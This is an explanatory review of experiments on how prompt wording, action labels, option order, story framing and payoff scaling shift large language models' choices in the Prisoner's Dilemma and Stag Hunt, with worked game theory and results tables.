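# How prompts and environments bias the strategic choices of large language models

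## Games, prompts and what counts as a bias

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People use them as chat assistants and increasingly as agents that negotiate, set prices or recommend a move in a conflict. In such tasks the best action depends on what somebody else does. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, and researchers have used its simplest games to see how LLMs behave. They repeatedly find that a model's choice can change when the wording changes, even though the stakes are the same.

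A model's strategic behaviour may be partly a reaction to phrasing and partly a disposition, meaning a tendency that persists across rewordings and situations and distinguishes the model from others. To tell how much each contributes, we need to establish what a game is, what a prompt (the text that a model receives) can change, and which changes should not affect the model's choices.

### Two games

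Most of the experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoff matrix, a table that gives each player's reward for every combination of actions, supplies the incentives. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, a study of how LLMs play the game inside different stories, use these numbers, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

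| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is strictly dominant for Player 1 because it gives a higher payoff whatever Player 2 does. The matrix is symmetric, so the same is true for Player 2. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

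Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. If both players cooperate, either one gains 2 points by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 point by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone loses 1 point.

The payoffs vary from study to study, but the dilemma remains because their order is the same. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses 8, 5, 10 and 0 for the same outcomes.

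The Stag Hunt has a different logic. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, but a stag takes both of them. Herr and colleagues use this matrix:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Player 2 hunts the stag, Player 1 gets 5 by hunting the stag too and 4 by hunting a hare. If Player 2 hunts a hare, Player 1 gets 0 by hunting the stag and 2 by hunting a hare. Matching the other player is always the better reply, so both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, but Herr and colleagues count only the first two. Both players prefer the stag outcome, but hunting a hare is safer because it always gives at least 2.

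Whether a player should hunt stag depends on the probability p that the other hunter will. The expected payoff is 5p for hunting stag and 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, for hunting hare, so stag is better when p is above two thirds. With the same payoff matrix, a player who puts p at 60% should hunt hare, and one who puts it at 70% should hunt stag.

Experiments usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which a model takes the cooperative action, such as hunting stag in the Stag Hunt. A low rate in that game may reflect only a pessimistic prediction about what the other player will do. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperating earns a player fewer points than defecting, whatever the other player does. Cooperating can still be reasonable for a player who also cares about the other's points, a concern that the payoff matrix leaves out.

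### One round or many

All of this assumes one-shot play, in which the players choose once and never meet again. In a repeated game, they face the same matrix each round and can see what happened before, so a player's choice can affect how the opponent treats them later. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a review, credits the game theorist Robert Aumann with showing how trigger strategies keep cooperation stable when play goes on indefinitely. A player with a trigger strategy cooperates as long as the opponent does and retaliates after a betrayal.

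In the harshest version, retaliation never ends. With the 3/3, 0/5, 5/0, 1/1 matrix and a probability d that another round follows, two players who keep cooperating earn 3/(1 − d) each on average. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is one half or more. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as *Predicting Human Cooperation* points out, and the theory of repeated games does not settle which of the two will emerge.

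If players know which round is last, a player who cares only about points defects in that round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Akata and colleagues therefore also treat defection as the rational choice in their repeated games, which have a fixed and known number of rounds.

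*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* summarises two laboratory comparisons of repeated and one-shot games. About 50–60% of people cooperated at the start of a repeated game, compared with 20–30% in one-shot games. By the last rounds of the repeated game, the rate had dropped to around 20%.

An experimenter therefore has to specify in the prompt which version of the game the model is playing. Robinson and Burden instruct their models to consider only the scenario at hand and to ignore future effects or a repeated version of the game. Without this instruction, a model that cooperates in a supposedly one-shot game could be responding sensibly to future effects or rounds that it inferred from the prompt.

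### How a model plays

The model receives the rules as ordinary text. The prompt that Herr and colleagues use describes a game with two players and simultaneous choices, and gives the four outcomes in sentences (if both choose A, each gains so many points, and so on). It also includes each player's preferences, a request for an action, and a required answer format. There is no actual opponent, and the points are not paid out. Herr and colleagues left out the game's name so that the model would have to work from the payoffs instead of repeating what it had learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma in training.

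The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because the same prompt can produce "A" on one run and "B" on the next, a single answer is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the question and count the answers. Herr and colleagues built 16 versions of the prompt for each game and ran each version 100 times.

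The measured effect of a prompt depends on the sampling temperature, which usually gets too little attention. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. If a rewording lowers the probability of "cooperate" from 51% to 49%, the cooperation rate hardly changes at temperature 1 but can fall from 100% to 0% at temperature 0. Both measurements are correct, but the effect looks much larger in the second, so a comparison between two wordings means little unless the temperature stays the same.

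### Presentation, situation and goal

A prompt can change three things, and studies of "bias" in LLM play often vary more than one of them at once.

An experiment can change how a fixed game is presented. The experimenter might swap the letters that stand for the two actions, list the actions in another order, or give the payoff matrix a new cover story, such as a business deal or a favour between friends. The change is payoff-preserving if the players, actions, information and incentives all stay the same. If such a change systematically shifts a model's choices, the shift is a prompt-induced bias, because nothing in the game justifies it.

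An experiment can also change the situation, for example by changing the opponent, the number of rounds, the messages players may send, or the deadline. Such environment changes often should alter behaviour, as when a game goes from one round to many. To call the result a bias, one has to show that the incentives do not justify the model's response, or that they justify a response the model does not make. For example, a model might keep cooperating with an opponent who defects in every round regardless. It would earn 0 points per round when it could earn 1 by defecting, and it would gain nothing later. This would be an environment-induced bias, at least if the model's only aim is points.

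A prompt can also change the model's goal. Herr and colleagues include a line that instructs the model to prioritise either its own gain or the common gain. A model that cooperates more under the common-gain line is following instructions, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do without them. The study also uses counterbalancing, which means running every arrangement of labels and order so that the effect of a letter can be separated from the choice itself. The letter B stands for the cooperative action in half of the runs and for the selfish one in the other half. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, shifted towards B under the self-gain line. Obedience cannot explain this shift, because B was no more selfish than A across the runs.

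Assigning a persona, a character or role for the model to adopt, can smuggle in a goal without stating one. (All of these changes work through text; researchers can also intervene on a model's internal representations directly.)

Some experiments are hard to classify as changing either the presentation of a game or the situation itself. Robinson and Burden used the same payoff matrix for every scenario, but they had an LLM write the scenarios and varied whether the two parties were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. This may change the situation as well as the presentation, because people expect further dealings with an ally, whatever the prompt says about ignoring the future. The scenarios also leave out the matrix's numbers, so the model has to guess what the outcomes are worth. In one scenario, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible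 loan terms, and one possible outcome is a short-term boost to reputation. On some guesses about the value of that boost, the scenario is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. A gap between the model's choices with allies and with enemies is therefore evidence of sensitivity to context, but it is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between two orderings of the same sentence.

### The invariance test

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, turn the idea of a payoff-preserving change into a formal test. Two prompts count as descriptions of the same game if a known relabelling of the actions converts one into the other and leaves every payoff where it was. An experimenter puts each prompt to the model many times, at the same settings, and records how often each action comes up. A model that responds only to the game should produce the same distribution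 of actions under both prompts. With two actions the comparison reduces to one subtraction:

gap = cooperation rate under prompt 2 − cooperation rate under prompt 1

Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari had GPT-3.5 play the Prisoner's Dilemma 300 times framed as a business meeting and 300 times framed as a conversation between friends. The model cooperated about 26 times in the business version (8.7%) and about 97 times in the friends version (32.3%), a gap of 23.7 percentage points. The counts are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues did not have the raw data and read the rates off the published charts.

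Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because with 300 runs per side its standard error is about 3 points. With only 20, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the same gap would be hard to tell from noise.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also convert the difference between the two distributions into a robustness score, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to its maximum. The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. It is harder to interpret than the plain gap because it stays high after moderate shifts. In the example above, the model almost quadrupled its cooperation and still scores about 0.93.

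Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues say explicitly that passing the test is not a sign of skill. A model can be perfectly invariant because it ignores the game. If it always answers "A", it will pass under any change of story, and only swapping the labels will reveal the problem. A failed test also doesn't show which of the two cooperation rates is the model's "true" one, and the model may not have a true rate.

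### The human precedent

The test predates language models and was used by Tversky and Kahneman (1981) in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one wording, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

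Five years later, Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* gave the name "invariance" to the principle that such answers violate: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". In a study of lung cancer treatments, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when shown how many patients survived, and 44% did when shown the same statistics as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

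Those problems involve one person deciding alone. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) studied the same question in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with American college students in one experiment and Israeli pilots and their instructors in another. Some players heard that they were playing the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game", though the rules and payoffs were identical. Players cooperated more in the Community Game, and *Another frame, another game?* (Gerlach and Jaeger, 2016) cites the experiment as evidence that a name can double the cooperation rate.

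Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Social framing effects* that a game's name affects cooperation by changing what players expect of each other. They found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action, and again when the players moved one after the other. If the name simply made people kinder, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. A CESifo working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), found the opposite effect in a repeated game, with higher contributions under the "Wall Street" name, but that effect also disappeared after the analysis controlled for players' beliefs.

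A game's name can carry information, so changing it may change more than the presentation. For someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators, the Prisoner's Dilemma works much like a Stag Hunt, and a name that both players hear hints at what the other will do. An LLM that cooperates more in a friendly story might be responding to the same sort of hint. Swapping the letters that label the options gives no such hint, so it is the stricter test of bias.

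Liberman and colleagues also tested whether a player's reputation predicted their choice, and found that it did not separate cooperators from defectors. In their experiment, the game's name, two words in the instructions, was a better predictor. It mattered far more than people who knew the players had expected. Reputation is, however, an imperfect measure of disposition.

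## Experiments that swap labels, option order and the meaning of words

Swapping the letters on two options is about the smallest change an experimenter can make to a game. Herr and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024 on three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o) and on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are dated, but the design is still useful because it separates causes that simpler experiments conflate.

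### Letters and places

They began with GPT-4o and the Stag Hunt. Their instructions resembled those of an experiment on people by Marianna Belloc and colleagues (2019), in which A stood for hare and B for stag. People who had to answer quickly hunted stag 62% of the time, and people with time to think did so 52.5% of the time. GPT-4o chose stag in all 400 quick answers and in 95% of the 400 answers that followed written reasoning. It looked like a more trusting version of the human players until Herr and colleagues swapped the letters:

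| Meaning of the letters | Stag, quick answers | Stag, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A = hare, B = stag | 100% | 95% |
| A = stag, B = hare | 24.7% | 0% |

GPT-4o chose B at least 75% of the time in every condition. Most of its apparent trust was a preference for the label B, regardless of what B stood for.

Counterbalancing alone would not have exposed this. The average of the two quick-answer rates is about 62%, the same as for hurried humans, and an experimenter who published only that average could have reported a remarkably human-like model. Neither arrangement of the letters produced anything close to 62%. (Nobody ran the swapped version on people. Herr and colleagues assume that it would make no difference to them, which is plausible.)

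The main experiment separates the effect of the letter B from the effect of being listed second, which this first comparison does not. Its 16 versions combine four two-way choices: which label the prompt mentions first, which label carries the cooperative action, whether the model should prioritise its own gain or the common gain, and which of these the other player prioritises. Herr and colleagues use the results to look for three biases.

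A model has a positional bias if the order in which the prompt mentions the labels affects which label it picks. GPT-4o had a strong positional bias. In quick Stag Hunt answers, it picked the second-listed label 75% of the time when A came first and 74% when B came first, so the letter itself hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 favored the first-listed label, picking A 67% of the time when A came first and B every time when B came first. Llama-3-8B almost always picked A when A came first, and split evenly between the two when B came first.

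Behavioural bias occurs when the priorities a model is told to follow affect which letter it chooses. Llama-3-8B chose A in every quick answer in both games when told to prioritise its own gain, but only half of the time when told to prioritise the common gain. As with GPT-3.5's shift towards B, the model's obedience to the instructions cannot explain this difference.

The third, payoff bias, is harder to accept as a bias. Herr and colleagues define it as a preference for the action with the largest possible gain, for the model or for both players together, when another action has the higher expected gain. They detect it by checking whether the model chooses a different letter when the payoffs attached to the letters change, but a player who reads the payoffs correctly will also change letters.

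One study argues that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o look cooperative only because of payoff bias, a tendency to fixate on a large number. GPT-4o took the cooperative action in 72% of its quick Prisoner's Dilemma answers, although the stated priorities called for it in only a quarter of the versions. In the study's matrix, however, mutual cooperation also gives the largest joint total (2 + 2, against 3 + 0 when one player defects). A model that fixates on that total would make the same choices as one that tries to get a good outcome for both players, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

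Herr and colleagues then scored the answers. In the Stag Hunt, stag counted as correct only if the other hunter prioritised the common gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating counted as correct only if both players did. Accuracy was lower whenever a model's bias pointed away from the correct answer, by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Stag Hunt, quick | Stag Hunt, reasoned | Prisoner's Dilemma, quick | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoned |
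|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 36.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 23.3 | 26.9 | 4.8 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 22.4 | 33.3 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o lost 34 points on average, the most of the four models, although it was the strongest on standard benchmarks. Written reasoning clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, but it did almost nothing for GPT-4o in the Stag Hunt, and it made GPT-4-Turbo's biases stronger.

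The sample answers in the paper's appendix suggest how reasoning can make things worse. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, A meant defecting and earned 1 or 3 points, while B meant cooperating and earned 0 or 2. GPT-4-Turbo wrongly wrote that A risked a score of 0, and chose B as the safer option. It defected in the samples for the other three arrangements. Herr and colleagues conclude that the model reasons towards an answer it already favours. The misread payoff fits this conclusion, but one sample per arrangement can only illustrate it.

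Herr and colleagues' significance tests deserve less weight than their percentages. The researchers recorded the model's single most probable answer on each run. For quick answers, this hardly varies between runs, so the 100 runs of each prompt are close to one observation repeated 100 times. This is probably why so many of the quick-answer figures are 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The tests nevertheless treat every run as a separate observation. The results describe these 16 prompts well but are weaker evidence about other prompts.

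### Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect"

Letters have no meaning of their own, but "cooperate" and "defect" do. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, kept the two words and exchanged their payoffs. The paper dates from May 2026, but its models are older: GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral. The payoffs are years in prison, so lower is better. Prisoner A, the model's role, serves:

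| A's choice | Standard: B cooperates | Standard: B defects | Exchanged: B cooperates | Exchanged: B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cooperate" | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| "defect" | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

After the exchange, "cooperate" is the self-interested move, because it gives the shorter sentence whatever B does. Answering "cooperate" is reasonable in this version, and also in the standard one, since the game is repeated and an opening offer of cooperation can help in later rounds. But a player who wants both prisoners to do well should switch to "defect" after the exchange, and a player who wants only the shortest sentence this round should switch from "defect" to "cooperate". Answering "cooperate" both times fits neither aim, which shows that the model chose based on the word.

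A player that responds only to the payoffs should choose "defect" in the exchanged version exactly as often as it chose "cooperate" in the standard one.

Ong tried three wordings. One names the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (the repeated game). Another drops the name but keeps the prisoners and the two words. The last describes a competition in which players lose dollars and choose X, in place of "cooperate", or Y, in place of "defect". Each model played the first round 20 times per condition, with and without written reasoning. The rates of "defect" (or Y) were:

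| Wording | Payoffs | GPT-4o, reasoned | GPT-4o, direct | Mistral-Nemo, reasoned | Mistral-Nemo, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Game named | Exchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnamed | Standard | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Unnamed | Exchanged | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| X and Y | Standard | 5% | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| X and Y | Exchanged | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

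When the prompt named the game, a player who followed the payoffs would have gone from 0% to 100%, but neither model's rate changed. This is partly excusable, because the prompt names a famous game and then gives rules that reverse it, and a careful human might suspect a misprint. The unnamed version has no such contradiction, but Mistral-Nemo still stayed close to "cooperate", while GPT-4o moved part of the way towards following the payoffs.

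With the labels X and Y, the payoff prediction is close to the observed results. The exchanged rates predicted from the standard rates were 95%, 75%, 89% and 100%, and the observed rates were 100%, 70%, 75% and 90%. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in samples of 20.

The design doesn't quite establish that neutral labels make the models respond to the payoffs. The X and Y prompt also replaces prison with money and prisoners with players. In addition, exchanging the payoffs changes which action the rules name first. In both versions, the first rule describes the outcome in which both players lose one dollar, so X comes first in the standard rules and Y in the exchanged ones. A model that always picked the first action named would go from choosing Y 0% of the time to 100%, regardless of the payoffs. Mistral-Nemo's direct answers showed a similar shift, from 0% to 90%.

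Results on GPT-4o may also not apply to other models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an experiment on whether models cooperate more with similar players, includes a standard one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Ong's game is repeated, so the two results don't conflict, but GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for its successors.

### Recognising a textbook game

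Ong's explanation is that the models recognise the game and apply what they learned about it in training, regardless of the payoffs in the prompt. Writing about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often recommends tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When the prompt named the game but swapped the payoffs, both models cited tit-for-tat in their written reasoning and opened with "cooperate", even though the swap had made it the hostile move.

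GPT-4o also recognised the game when the prompt didn't name it. In one sample it correctly copied the prison terms for mutual cooperation and mutual defection from the altered rules, but used the textbook terms for the other outcomes, with the defector going free and the cooperator serving five years. Ong attributes the choice of "cooperate" to this mistake. The mistake can't fully explain the choice, because under the misread terms defecting gives a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does. GPT-4o seems to have followed its habit of opening with "cooperate" despite those payoffs.

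Reasoning seems to have strengthened the habit here. GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70% of the unnamed, exchanged games without reasoning and in only 35% with it, a suggestive gap of a little over two standard errors. When the options were labelled X and Y, reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the rate from 70% to 100%. Written reasoning may give a model more room to recall the textbook when familiar words are present and to calculate when they aren't.

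A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to the cause of its choice, though. A better test removes the familiar cues one at a time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did this with two sizes each of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The next versions removed that statement, then the name, then rescaled the payoffs without changing the game's structure, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The first player cooperated at these rates:

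| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium statement | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The word "Cooperate" affected the choices of the three larger models far more than the name of the game did. They almost always cooperated when the prompt included the word, but their play became mixed and noisy when it was removed. This is cleaner evidence than the X and Y wording in Ong's experiment, because the last step replaces only the two words.

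By contrast, Llama-3-8B defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated far more when the name was removed. If it was drawing on textbook knowledge, it applied the lesson that defection is the equilibrium, while GPT-4o applied another textbook lesson, that good players open with cooperation. Recognizing the game can therefore explain why a model ignores the stated payoffs, but it does not by itself predict whether the model will cooperate or defect.

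Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. In six of these games, defecting is the dominant strategy, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The larger models, which had cooperated in every round of the named game, cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds in these six.

The models still played poorly when the familiar words were removed. Across the 48 games, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, and Llama-3-70B in none. No model came close in the twelve games where players have to randomise. Neutral labels remove one influence on a model's choices, but it would be a mistake to treat the choices it makes under them as its real strategy.

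Earlier evaluations found that strong models often choose equilibrium actions in classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but a model could do that by recalling published solutions. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a new payoff matrix at every training step. Before this training, the success rate was 2% on games with five to seven actions per player. After training only on games with two or three actions per player, it averaged 61% with one method and 37% with another. This improvement shows that training on new payoff matrices can teach a model something that carries over to games it has never seen. The low initial success rate doesn't prove that earlier successes came from memory, because the test games were larger as well as unfamiliar.

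### From observation to action

All of these experiments infer what happens inside the model from its outputs. To find where good play breaks down, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, split a decision into what the model observes, what it infers about the opponent, and what it does.

One of Sobotka and colleagues' tasks is a repeated game with two actions, A and B, and randomly drawn payoffs. The model sees the moves so far but isn't told the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these numbers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose, and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the opponent's true probability from them. They tested the probe on games not used in the fitting.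 They call the probe's estimate an internal belief, meaning only that the information is present in the hidden state and easy to extract. For comparison, they also asked the model directly for its estimate.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tasks across three kinds of game. To check whether the probes were doing the inferring themselves, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the raw moves and payoffs. This formula predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because that strategy is close to a simple count of past moves. It predicted the game's equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did better, so in at least that case the model itself had computed something useful.

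The models then made poor use of the information. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by choosing the action with the higher expected payoff given the probe's estimate of the opponent. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

Part of the loss came from the letters labeling the options. When A was the best reply to the probe's estimate, Llama 3.1 70B often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best reply, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The choice can be easy. In one sample prompt, B gives 9.6 or 7.9 points and A gives 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better by at least 3.5 points whatever the opponent does.

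A was also the first option in these prompts, so Sobotka and colleagues reran the games with B listed first. A still received the extra probability. Llama 3.1 70B's bias therefore depended on the letter, whereas GPT-4o's bias in the experiments of Herr and colleagues depended on the option's position. Experimenters who reverse only the order would miss part of the letter bias. If they swap only which action gets which letter, they could not tell whether a bias comes from the letter or the position.

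The probes' accuracy hardly changed when the labels were B and A, or Z and Y. The letters left the models' estimate of the opponent intact but distorted how the models acted on it, a distinction that behaviour alone could not show. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the estimate into the prompt, the models favoured A less, but they did not consistently earn more.

It remains unclear whether the models normally act on the quantity that the probe detects. Pushing the hidden states in the probe's direction had a modest effect, moving play towards the expected strategy in about 70% of repeated games, compared with 50% expected by chance. Sobotka and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

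Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated, after each layer of Llama-3-8B, which action the model would choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimate favoured defection for about three quarters of the layers, jumped to 95% cooperation near the end, and fell to 39% at the last layer. When the actions were labelled Circle and Square, the late jump disappeared, which supports their claim that the words trigger it. But the pattern across layers was the same whether or not the prompt named the game, even though naming it changed the model's play a great deal. The jump may be part of how the word affects the model, but it does not determine the model's choice.

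### Counterbalanced tests on newer models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the letter test on three more recent models. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without reasoning, leaned towards B. B was also the second option, so the bias could be towards either the letter or the position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked through the problem on a scratchpad first, showed little of this bias. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its estimate of the opponent before choosing, which resembles the change that had helped Llama 3.1 70B. Reasoning seems to reduce the bias more in these models than it did in GPT-4-Turbo, at least in games with two actions.

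*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests whether the order of options affects models' choices in games with hidden information, such as Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. It presents the same decision point with the options in their usual order and in reverse. Models from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families chose the same action in both orders at 82%, 71% and 87% of these points, respectively, and the same list position at 13%, 16% and 2%. This suggests that the models mostly did not choose by position.

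Mistral's score is less impressive than it looks because it passed in Leduc poker by giving the same action at all 177 decision points, regardless of its cards. At the other 55 points, it kept its action only about 45% of the time.

Some experiments from 2026 still don't vary the labels or the option order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of messages between players, always presents the options as A and B, in that order, and always lists the payoffs in the same sequence. Its appendix lists this as an unresolved question. A is the cooperative action in all four games, so a model biased towards A would look cooperative in every one.

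*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest counterbalanced test. It covers 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and uses six pairs of neutral labels and a random order of options. Cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A preference for a label or position cannot produce a spread like that. If a share s of a model's choices follows the label or position and the rest follow the game, random assignment makes half of s cooperative and half not. So s can be at most twice the rate of the less common choice. That limit is 3% for a model that cooperates 1.5% of the time and 57% for one that cooperates 71.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, which puts its limit at 97%, so label or position could account for nearly all its choices.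 Determining whether such a model responds to the game or mostly to the label or position requires its cooperation rate for each arrangement separately.

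## Experiments that rescale the payoffs or translate the prompt

When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rescaled the payoffs of their unnamed Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-8B went from mixed play to cooperating in every round. Other experimenters rescale payoffs as a routine check. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* includes rescaled games, and one pricing study varies the currency unit. Whether a model should make the same choices after rescaling depends on what the numbers represent.

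### When scale should not matter

If the payoffs in a game are utilities, they measure how much a player wants each outcome. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the player's preferences unchanged. Two linked studies use the Prisoner's Dilemma below, in which the payoffs are years in prison, so lower is better. Option A is to defect and option B is to cooperate.

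| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

Multiplying every entry in the payoff matrix by a positive scale λ leaves defection dominant. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1's penalty is 2λ for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If Player 2 defects, the penalties are 10λ and 6λ. Cooperating therefore adds 2λ or 4λ to Player 1's penalty, so defecting is better whatever Player 1 expects Player 2 to do. Totals over several rounds are also multiplied by λ, so the ranking of any two plans for a repeated game stays the same.

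Because years in prison and money are not utilities, rescaling them can change a player's best choice, but only if something else in the decision doesn't scale. A player who cares only about their own sentence should still defect in a single round at any scale, because defecting always shortens it. But suppose a player dislikes betraying a partner about as much as one extra year in prison. If the partner cooperates, cooperating adds 2λ years to the player's own sentence, so this player cooperates when λ is below 0.5 and defects above it. By contrast, scale doesn't affect a player who counts the partner's years at a fixed fraction of their own. Cooperating with a cooperator adds 2λ years to their own sentence and takes 8λ off the partner's, so it is worthwhile if the fraction is above a quarter, whatever λ is.

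Extreme scales also make the prison story less realistic. Mutual cooperation means about a week in prison at λ = 0.01 and 2,000 years at λ = 1000. At the larger scale, the lone cooperator's 10,000 years is no worse than 2,000, because both exceed a human lifetime.

Rescaling the payoffs strictly preserves the game only if they are utilities. If they are years or money, cooperation can reasonably change somewhat, but one would expect the change to be fairly smooth.

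### Five models at ten scales

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2026) tested five models on this game at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1000. Three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) are the small, cheap members of their families. Two copies of a model played ten rounds against each other in one of five languages, and the prompt described each copy as either cooperative or selfish. There were 40 games for each combination of model, language and scale, which makes 10,000 games, or 20,000 "agent-games" counting each player separately.

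The experiments used FAIRGAME, software that fills a prompt template in each language with the payoffs and the history of play, sends it to the model, and converts the reply into an action. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had already used it in *FAIRGAME* to show that outcomes depend on the model, the language and the assigned personality.

Averaged over languages and personas, the five models cooperated at these rates:

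| Scale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 47.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 54.0% | 69.4% | 49.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.25 | 37.1% | 64.4% | 87.2% | 45.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 59.8% | 80.0% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 57.6% | 77.4% | 41.6% | 80.9% |
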